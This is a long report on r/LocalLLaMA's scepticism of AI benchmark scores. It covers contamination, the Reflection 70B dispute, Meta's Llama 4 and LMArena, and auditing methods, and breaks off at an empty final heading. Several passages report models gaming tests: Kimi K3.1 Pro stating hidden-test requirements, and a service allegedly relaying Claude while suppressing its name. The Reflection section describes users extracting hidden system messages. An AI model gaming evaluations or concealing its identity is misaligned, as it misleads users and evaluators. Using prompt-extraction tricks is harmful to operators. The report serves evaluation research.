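# r/LocalLLaMA's distrust of AI benchmarks and its own tests of models

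## The forum and the scores its members distrust

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run AI language models on their own computers instead of using them through a company's service. It opened in March 2023, weeks after Meta released LLaMA, the family of models that gave the forum its name and made running a capable model at home popular. Members compare new models, help each other install them and share modified versions. Many also doubt the test scores that developers publish with each release, and some run tests of their own.

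The name r/LocalLLaMA, which refers to Meta's Llama models, is out of date. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, noted that the forum's stated purpose was to discuss Meta's models, but that its posts in the first year already covered policy, news, programming and the commercial models of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. The most used family of open models is now Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

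### Who takes part, and how anyone knows

Hudson and colleagues placed the forum in the top 5% of Reddit's communities by size. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the forum so far, reports that it was in the top 1% by 28 April 2025. Lee and colleagues collected what members wrote between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. They removed bots, one-word comments and anything deleted, which left 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments by 61,408 commenters.

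Casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry all post on r/LocalLLaMA. One commenter quoted by Lee and colleagues helps develop llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home; others sell customised models to businesses. Nobody knows the proportions of each group, and 99% of the forum's users have no label beside their names showing what they do. Reddit's users as a whole skew young and male.

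The account below of members' opinions relies on academic studies and press reports, not the threads themselves, and the studies are skewed in what they cover. Lee and colleagues used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, picked 23 that were relevant to their questions, and drew their sample from the posts with the most comments. One researcher then read and coded the sample (134 posts by one count in the paper, 124 by another). The sampled threads averaged 119 comments each, while the average for the whole collection works out to about 14, so a careful test that drew three replies was unlikely to be included. Lee and colleagues were also studying openness, why people adopt local models and how members solve problems together, so they cover benchmarks only incidentally. Their collection ends in January 2025, before Meta released Llama 4.

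Hudson and colleagues searched a smaller collection, 11,377 comments from the forum's first ten months, for technical terms from software testing. These terms appeared in about 0.8% of threads. That figure is a poor guide to how much members test because, as the researchers observed, members seldom use the academic terms.

Lee and colleagues found that the forum's members disagreed about what "open source" should mean for a model and about whether local models could match the best commercial ones. Neither study polled the membership, so "members' distrust" in this report means a complaint that recurs in the sources, not a majority view.

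People who build models have nonetheless treated the forum as a judge. Lee and colleagues write that industry leaders trust it as a source on new releases, and they cite a post and a lecture. In the 2023 post, which their reference list reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote, "I pretty much only trust two LLM evals right now" ("evals" are evaluations). He named Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and the forum's comments section. The lecture is by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. One post and one lecture are thin evidence for a claim about an industry. Karpathy praised the comments, where many people report briefly on what happened when they tried a model, rather than any test members had designed.

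### Benchmarks, leaderboards and test setups

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark score or by users' votes.

Both kinds of leaderboard date from the forum's first months. Lambert's *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, published in Interconnects, describes an early example of each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, ran a set of standard benchmarks automatically for its Open LLM Leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and, since 2026, Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) explains that a formula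 like the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into a ranking.

These tools began as a convenience for builders. In the lecture *Aligning Open Language Models*, Lambert recalls that small teams in 2023 could not afford to pay people to compare answers the way Anthropic did, and wanted something an engineer could run and read within 10 to 15 minutes.

Developers soon began to use scores for marketing as well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a popular program for running benchmarks, call evaluations "advertisements" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Developers need them to justify enormous investments and win customers, so they have reason to pick tasks and ways of asking the questions that make their models look good. Lambert had made the point more rudely in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, mocking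 Microsoft and OpenAI for answering Google's new Gemini models with a lead of 0.06 on one obscure benchmark. Lambert advised waiting before judging any new model.

A developer can make a model look better without inventing results, because a score depends on the test setup as well as the model. The setup includes the prompt format, the settings, any tools the model may use, the software and the numerical precision of the weights. Biderman and colleagues gave several models the same science questions, from a benchmark called ARC, in two common formats. In the first, the model sees only the question, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. In the second, the model sees all the lettered options and chooses a letter. Mistral-7B, a small French model, scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from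 38.0% to 26.6%, about what random guessing among four options would score. No format is neutral across models, so a developer who reports a score without the setup leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

### What a downloaded model lets people check

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and run the model on suitable hardware. They can then rerun the developer's benchmark, change one part of the setup at a time, and ask the model questions that no developer has seen. The downloaded file doesn't change, so another member can repeat the test on the identical model.

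Users of a closed service have less to work with. Biderman and colleagues list the obstacles. Some developers published scores for models that they never released in any form, so that their own numbers were the only ones in existence. Many paid services withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, which many standard benchmarks need. Running a full set of benchmarks through a paid service is expensive, and the cost falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. The company can also change the model without notice. Members told of unannounced updates that broke their work, and one wrote, in a comment that Lee and colleagues quote, "I want to know that the llm isn't augmented behind the API". (An API is the connection through which a customer's software reaches the company's model.)

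A model's weights do not come with a readable list of what it was trained on, and many developers who release weights keep the training data private. Some members refuse to call such models open source for that reason.

Hardware is the other limit. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. By Lambert's figures, many consumer graphics cards have only 24 to 32 gigabytes, while an A100, a data-centre card, has about 80. Members therefore use quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes about 16 gigabytes and fits. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the usual tools, llama.cpp and its file format GGUF, which offers versions from 2 to 8 bits so that users can choose how much quality to give up to save memory. The loss of quality may be slight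 or serious, and Lee and colleagues found that volunteers often released quantized versions without measuring it in any standard way. If a member's score is lower than the one the developer published, the developer may have exaggerated, or quantization may have made the model worse.

### Four different complaints

People who say they distrust a score may mean that nobody else can reproduce it, that the test was in the model's training data, that the developer tested a different model from the one it released, or that the test measures the wrong thing. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false, and each takes different evidence to settle.

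Rerunning a benchmark and getting a different score proves little unless the setups match. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three independent versions of MMLU in which the scores differed widely and even the order of the models changed. Chance also affects scores, especially on small benchmarks. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, the ordinary margin of error is about six points either way, wider than many of the leads that developers announce. A failed reproduction becomes serious when outsiders have followed the developer's disclosed setup and the gap is still too large to be explained by chance. A dispute of this kind broke out in 2024 over Reflection 70B, an open-weight model with remarkable published scores.

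Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers train on vast amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions. Contamination can inflate a model's score. For example, a model might be able to solve 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark without having seen the questions, but have memorised the answers to 200 that are no harder or easier than the rest. It gets those 200 right and solves 60% of the other 800, which is 480. Its published score is then 68%, from 680 correct answers.

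The gain is 8 points rather than 20 because the model would have solved 120 of the 200 memorised questions anyway. If *s* is the share of questions a model can solve without memorisation and *m* is the share it has memorised, its score is *s* + *m*(1 − *s*). With the same 200 answers memorised, a model that can solve 30% of the questions would score 44%, while one that can solve 90% would score 92%. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores most. It can also reverse a ranking, because the model that scores 68% here can solve only 60% of the questions, yet it ranks above an uncontaminated model that scores 65%.

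Rerunning the benchmark would not expose the contamination, because the model scores 68% every time, on anyone's machine. An outsider who knew which questions the model had memorised could see that it scores 100% on those and 60% on the rest, but outsiders can't identify the memorised questions without the training data. They can only reword the questions, or write new ones meant to be equally difficult, and see whether the score drops towards 60%. Even a drop is not conclusive, since the new questions may be harder.

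Developers can also raise a score without any contamination. Biderman and colleagues report that people tuned models to the exact question format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the symbols that separated parts of a prompt. Benchmaxxing is the forum's slang for raising benchmark scores by methods that do not improve the model equally on other work. The term includes training on test questions, but an accusation of benchmaxxing does not necessarily mean that a developer did this.

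A reproducible, uncontaminated score can still mislead if it belongs to a different version of the model. Developers often make several versions of a model before they release one. Some companies tested several private variants on LMArena, and in 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with the ranking of a version different from the one people could download. Open weights help a great deal here because members can compare the released model's answers with those that earned the ranking. Customers of a closed service have to take the company's word that they are using the model it announced. Quantization causes a milder form of the same problem when the developer scores the full-precision model and someone at home runs a 4-bit copy.

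The remaining complaint is that the test measures the wrong thing, which rerunning it cannot fix. People mostly care about a model's MMLU score as a proxy for something broader, such as usefulness at work, but Biderman and colleagues argue that for many benchmarks nobody has shown that the score is a valid proxy. Popular knowledge tests resemble school exams far more than they resemble what people ask of a model. A member who wants help with a long story, or with a program of thousands of lines, learns little from the results of a multiple-choice test, however honestly the developer ran it.

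Biderman and colleagues add that people who work with language models commonly rate the impression they form after an hour or so of use at least as highly as benchmarks. Forum members call this a vibe check, and researchers call it vibe-testing. A user tries the model on their own prompts and judges the answers by their own standards. This comes closer than a published score to what that user wants to know, but it has no fixed tasks or scoring rule, so two users who disagree have no simple way to find out why.

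## Reflection 70B and suspicions of training on the test

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small New York startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to draft an answer, look for mistakes and correct them before replying. In *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Davison quotes Shumer's claims that the model "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" and "clobbers" Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times as large.

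Shumer gave much of the credit to Glaive AI, whose platform had generated the training data. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, had also supplied the benchmark scores. The Decoder (2024) reported at the launch that HyperWrite had checked for contamination with a tool from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. That check did not test whether anyone else could reproduce the scores.

### The download and the private service

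Two days later Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, published its own MMLU result for Reflection. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Reflection scored the same as Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Reddit users pointed to a comparison on the code-sharing site GitHub in which Reflection looked like a variant of Llama 3, not 3.1.

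Shumer blamed the upload to Hugging Face, saying that the files there were a mixture of several models and that the company's internal version did better. He uploaded the weights again. In a post quoted by DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?*, he admitted "there's still an issue" and said that training had started over. Retraining was a strange remedy, because if a good copy was running on a server, HyperWrite only had to upload that copy.

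Shumer instead gave selected testers access to the internal version through a private API. Artificial Analysis saw "impressive performance but not to the level of the initial claims", but could not verify which model it was testing. It also asked why HyperWrite had not released the weights behind the service. According to The Decoder, the new weights on Hugging Face then did significantly worse than the private service had. Either the two models were different, or something in the test setup differed greatly.

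### Signs of another company's model

Users who tried the service began to suspect that it was passing their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, and returning the answers as Reflection's. Some of their evidence came from tokenisation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different families of models split the same text differently. Services usually charge by the token, so they report the count. In a recent example from Willison, a prompt asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle is 10 tokens at OpenAI and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but 30 with Opus 4.7.

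To test a suspect service, a user can send it a set of unusual strings and compare the token counts with those of the advertised model and the suspected one. The user can also limit the length of the reply and see where the text breaks off. A match on one short prompt proves little, since OpenAI and Opus 4.6 both count 10 tokens for the pelican prompt, but matches across many strings are much less likely to be accidental.

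The test suited this case well because further training on text written by Claude can teach a Llama model to call itself Claude, but does not normally change its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. A service running Reflection should therefore have counted tokens the way Llama does.

Users also tried to extract the system message, the instructions that an operator places before each user's prompt, normally out of sight. If the operator has told the model to hide its name, the extracted message would reveal that. Even when users can't extract the text, token counts can show that it exists. When Willison sent the word "hi" to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the service counted 86 tokens, which suggests a hidden message of about 85. The model refused to reveal it.

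In a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user gileneo, people listed the evidence against Reflection's service: the tokenisation, an extracted system message, and replies with the word "Claude" missing. One of them argued that an honest mistake in routing requests could not explain the missing word. Another user, nisten, thought the accusers had drawn conclusions from one faulty connection that nobody could reproduce. In a second discussion, *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5* (Enigrand, 2024), nisten asked why no one on "local-llama" was running the model at home and posting the results. Enigrand, who had opened the discussion, answered that testing the downloaded file could not settle what the service was running. Enigrand was right, but nisten's complaint was also fair, because the published scores were supposed to be for the file.

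The best-known accusation came on 8 September from an X user called Shin Megami Boson, who collected screenshots and accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community". Shumer apologised two days later, writing that he had got ahead of himself. Chaudhary denied serving any other company's model. He acknowledged that people had seen a different tokeniser and output that skipped words such as "Claude", and said he was trying to understand why. He also admitted he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

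Researchers have since studied how to detect when a service substitutes one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares methods that include asking the model for its identity and running benchmarks on it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models departed from the reference weights. Such a departure is weaker evidence of substitution than the signs people found in Reflection's service, because quantization alone can cause it.

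### The post-mortem

Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem together with weights, training data and code. He blamed a bug in the scoring code, which had mishandled responses from an external API and inflated some results, including those on MATH and GSM8K. A second report by VentureBeat (2024) gives the old and new scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | September 2024 | Post-mortem |
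|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked to host Reflection, counted at least four that had changed. They could disagree because neither had set in advance how far a score could differ and still count as reproduced. The fall on HumanEval was about three problems out of 164, which chance could easily explain, but the fall of 8.9 points on MATH is far more serious. Chaudhary also said that tests had found no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks.

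Chaudhary still denied using Claude or filtering any words, and said that some of the odd behaviour could be reproduced with Reflection itself. On r/LocalLLaMA, a user called FuckSides objected that Chaudhary had had a month and could have used it to train a new model that sometimes claimed to be Claude, then offered its behaviour as the innocent explanation. VentureBeat reported no evidence that he had done so, but the objection is a good one because files released in October cannot prove what a server was running in September.

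Another Reddit user, DangerousBenefit, searched the released training data and found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times. That suggests OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote much of the data and nobody cleaned it properly, but it does not explain the tokeniser.

Artificial Analysis showed that the model it first tested did not reach the published MMLU score, and Chaudhary's rerun showed that some of the other scores had been too high. The claim that Claude was behind the private service is a strong inference from the service's outputs, since it explains both the tokeniser and the missing word, but Chaudhary disputed it and outsiders could not inspect the server. The allegation of fraud is a separate claim about what the two men knew. Chaudhary said Shumer had no access to the service's code or servers. If that is true, Shumer could have been wrong about the model without lying. Artificial Analysis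 and users of X and Hugging Face did most of the testing that mattered. The forum's reported contribution was mainly to scrutinise the explanation afterwards.

### Accusations against models whose scores hold up

Rerunning a benchmark, which exposed Reflection, cannot show that a model has memorised the answers. Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, warned that gaming a benchmark was simple enough for student homework, The Decoder reported. A developer could train on paraphrased test questions, or on new ones written to resemble them. This worry is also common outside the forum. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies critical of benchmarks and found contamination and gaming among the recurring problems.

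Many accusations rest on a model's uneven results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, quote a Hugging Face user who called Alibaba's Qwen3 235B "a grossly overfit mess". The user argued that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 so heavily on coding, mathematics and science that it knew less about the world than the company's older and smaller Qwen2 72B, and scored lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. If the comparison is right, it shows a trade-off that many users would dislike, but it does not show that Alibaba trained on test questions, since the company may have decided that its customers wanted a model that was better at programming. Liu and colleagues print no reply from Alibaba.

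The evidence against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026, is more specific. It comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the result. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of attempts, the model's output stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. They found no such statements from its predecessor, Kimi K3. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and found such statements on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3.

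One of their examples may have an innocent explanation. Asked to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforced, although the instructions gave none. Textbooks on harmony give such ranges, so they might have come from there rather than from the tests. An experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker is stronger evidence. They edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule. The main text of the paper by Qin and colleagues includes no response from Moonshot.

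### Searching for copied text

*IronLLM* (2026), a paper on compact models for robots and similar devices, describes one way a developer can search its training data for test questions. The developers looked for five-word sequences that the training data shared with benchmark questions, gave rarer sequences more weight and inspected borderline cases by hand. They then searched part of the data by meaning to catch reworded questions. Excluding the contaminated questions changed most scores only slightly.

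Searching for matching words misses paraphrases, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines how translating a test into another language can hide a copy. More fundamentally, outsiders cannot search private training data, so they must trust the developer's account of its own search.

Outsiders can instead look for copied text in what the model writes. Qin and colleagues did this with four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if it appeared nowhere in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the reference answer.

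The models differed greatly across 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0.8% and 0%. ERNIE wrote out questions in the order of the test set and copied a misspelling, "examble", from one programming problem. A model could hardly do this without having trained on the text. The result shows at least carelessness, but it does not establish intent, because contamination can be accidental. The paper's main text gives no explanation from Baidu.

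The method can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and Qin and colleagues advise readers to disregard those matches. They also warn that a model may have trained on questions it did not reproduce.

To measure how much the leaks had raised scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. This penalty is too severe to estimate ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six problems that had not leaked, but its score fell from 100% to 3.66% because the other 158 were marked wrong.

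The published figures allow a rough alternative. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.21% before the penalty and 17.21% after it. It therefore answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly, and about 86% of the remaining fifth. The gap is about 6 points, whereas the penalty removed 74. Memorisation may have added more than 6 points, since some of the remaining questions may have leaked undetected. Still, a model can memorise most of a test and be nearly as good at such questions as its score implies.

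Other methods look for statistical traces of memorisation, such as unusual confidence in the wording of a test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried three recent methods under realistic conditions and found that they gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had trained on. This matters because many benchmarks include practice questions that developers are free to use.

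### Rewriting the questions

A model that has memorised the answer to a task should do worse when the task is changed slightly. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies this idea to 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. It alters the requirements or the starting code, for example by specifying lowercase filenames, and adjusts the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

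Memorisation could cause such drops, but so could the added requirements, which give any model more to get wrong. Comparing the two models is more informative than looking at either drop alone, because extra difficulty should affect both. Kimi lost 15.8 points and DeepSeek 13.3, but on 89 tasks the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance, so these results add little to the case against Kimi in particular. Rewriting questions can also miss contamination if the developer trained on many variants of each one, as Fan described.

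### Asking questions newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training data was collected, so LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions and programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) instead measures how well base models predict newly published text, which is harder to game but further from what most people want a model to do.

Older tests offer little such protection. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 159 entries on two software bug-fixing benchmarks. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all the leading models runs into 2024 or later. Closed models did significantly worse on the samples the researchers judged uncontaminated.

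The dates are often uncertain. When a developer had not published a model's training cutoff, *BenchChecker* assumed it was three months before release. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a new question may be based on older material the model already knows, in which case keeping the question secret does not help. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose makers had kept it off the public web until its release, but warned that even such a test may become partly contaminated within months.

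Models that search the web can find answers published after their training ended. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes an experiment in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, where some of the test data was stored. The models had been able to look up answers during the test. Someone running an open-weight model at home can prevent this by switching off its internet access. The new questions may still be harder than the old ones. Giving the same questions to several models whose training ended at different times helps to separate the effect of difficulty from that of having trained on the questions.

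### Ordinary reasons for a different score

Most failures to match a published score are not cases like Reflection. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 662 Hugging Face discussions about 38 popular models. Only 12 concerned benchmark scores, and about half of those involved trouble reproducing them. In one, a user reported 66.64 where the developer had published 68.4. In another, a user had to guess the prompt for a test of questions about images, got 20.2, and asked for the developer's script.

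These discussions, about six in all, cannot show how often reproduction fails, because people who match a published score have little reason to post about it and most users never try. The examples do show how little information a user may have when a score doesn't match. Liu and colleagues found that scores often differed noticeably even when people used the recommended software and settings. Without the developer's script, a user cannot tell what caused a gap of less than two points.

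Hardware also affects results on long tasks, because a model running on a slow computer can fail a task that it would have finished with a few more minutes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adjusted the time, processing power and memory allowed for each task, and fewer attempts ran out of time than in version 3.0.

The setup can make a much larger difference than this. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes the test's organisers, ARC Prize, who verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Someone who expected the first score and measured the second would have seen a drop of almost 30 points, more than three times the fall in Reflection's MATH score,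 even if nobody had trained on the test or swapped the model.

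## Llama 4 and the distrust of LMArena

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new Llama 4 with a high rating from LMArena. People who tried the released model found that it behaved quite differently from the one on the site, because Meta had entered another version. The dispute soon spread to LMArena itself, whose ranking many people trusted because visitors keep asking new questions.

### From votes to ratings

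LMArena ranks models from blind votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because a simple count of wins would favor models that met weaker opponents. The method gives each model a strength, chosen so that the strengths best explain all the votes. If two models have strengths *p* and *q*, the first should win a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of their contests.

The published ratings put these strengths on the scale used in chess. A model rated *A* has this expected win rate against a model rated *B*:

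1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes. With a 10-point lead it should win only 51.4%, an advantage no individual user would notice. Yet models 10 points apart can be several places apart on a crowded leaderboard.

The method can rank models that were never compared directly, as long as they were compared with some of the same models and voters keep giving them similar tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when the tasks change. One of its four simulated models beat another 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% of the time on a different type. When the researchers retired the second model before the mix of tasks changed, the final ranking of all four was wrong.

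### The launch of Llama 4

Before Llama 4's release, members of r/LocalLLaMA suspected that Meta was testing models on LMArena, and discussed "possible Llama 4 prototypes" in a thread. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, later linked to the thread and explained that a company could enter seven anonymous models and announce only the one with the highest score, which would usually beat a single entry's score through luck alone. The reader guessed that Meta had entered at least seven.

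Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. Maverick appeared in second place on LMArena with a rating of 1417, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement disclosed that the rating came from "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. Willison (2025), an experienced reader, missed this wording when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and later added a correction.

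Most forum members could not easily check the released models at home. Maverick has 400 billion weights and Scout has 109 billion. Although each uses only 17 billion at a time, the computer must hold them all in memory. Willison cites a test in which Scout needed about 61 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, more than two high-end gaming cards have together. Many people therefore tried Llama 4 through hosting companies, which had not had time to set it up properly.

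Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that the forum was "not happy with Llama 4". Lambert thought Meta had neglected people whose computers have little memory, and called the LMArena results "fake" because Meta had not released the model that produced them. But the released Maverick seemed "quite smart" to Lambert, with a more reasonable tone than the experimental version.

Maverick had mixed results in independent tests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it scored 49 on an index from Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53. In a test of understanding long stories by the fiction site Fiction.live, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had advertised that Maverick could handle a million tokens. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places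 the model 15th of the 101 that the research group tracked at the time, which is respectable but far below the second place that a version of Maverick had reached on LMArena.

On 8 April LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with the prompts, both answers and the votes, and promised to test the version on Hugging Face. In these contests, the model wrote long answers with heavy formatting and frequent emoticons. By 12 April the released Maverick was listed separately on the leaderboard, in 32nd place.

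### Meta's explanations and the rumour about test sets

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the company had released the models as soon as they were ready and that hosts would need several days to get them "dialed in". There is some evidence for this. When Willison asked Scout to summarise a discussion through one service, the model repeated "The reason)" until it ran out of tokens, but through another service it followed the instructions. Scoring also accounted for part of Scout's initial low score on the Artificial Analysis index, which rose from 36 to 43 after Artificial Analysis began to accept answers worded as "The best answer is A". Neither problem explains the fall from 2nd to 32nd, since Meta had said the high rating belonged to a different version.

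A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives a translation. The writer claimed to have resigned from Meta after managers suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable. The claim spread to X and Reddit. Al-Dahle replied that it was "simply not true and we would never do that".

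The post, as Neowin quotes it, includes no documents or data, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. In *Llama does not look good 4 anything*, Mowshowitz judged the accusation probably false, although he was otherwise scathing about Meta. He notes that a developer who trains on more than 22 trillion tokens has to work hard to keep benchmark questions out, so some contamination would not prove intent. The discovery that Meta had entered a special model on LMArena made the rumour more believable, but it is evidence of tuning a model to please voters, which requires no test answers.

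Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, soon confirmed the tuning in a podcast interview that Willison (2025) quotes. He said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He argued that LMArena was easy to game and a poor guide to what Meta's customers want. He may be right, but Meta had made the rating a centrepiece of the launch less than a month before.

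In 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was a senior insider, but he said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. His account suggests that Meta also switched versions for benchmarks other than LMArena, but no one has shown which versions produced the other published scores. His account does not support the claim about test sets, which remains unproved.

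### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The paper by Singh and colleagues, published at the end of April 2025, shifted attention from Meta's conduct to LMArena's. The researchers combined data from about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find models being tested privately, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity.

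"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in the weeks before Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Its count confirmed the forum's suspicion about prototypes and the newsletter reader's guess of at least seven.

Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had submitted several open-weight models. They disclose that the study grew out of their belief that LMArena was showing one of their models to voters too rarely. They have an interest in the result, so the parts that others can check deserve more weight than the study's indignant tone.

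"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly argues that developers can inflate a model's rating by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. LMArena collects a limited number of votes, so a model's measured rating is its true rating plus luck. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their measured ratings would still have differed, and the highest would on average have been about two standard deviations above the mean. If the developer then published only that rating, readers would mistake the luck for quality.

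Singh and colleagues entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about two standard deviations, or 20 points, by luck. That would raise its expected win rate against an equal model only from 50% to 53%, but it would be enough to pass several rivals in the middle of the table.

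Real variants differ in quality, so a developer can gain more by choosing among them. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a difference in quality. But the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much the company gained by choosing among them, or whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27.

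The paper also criticizes how unevenly LMArena's data is shared among developers. A developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt the site sends it. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. Past prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

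### LMArena's reply

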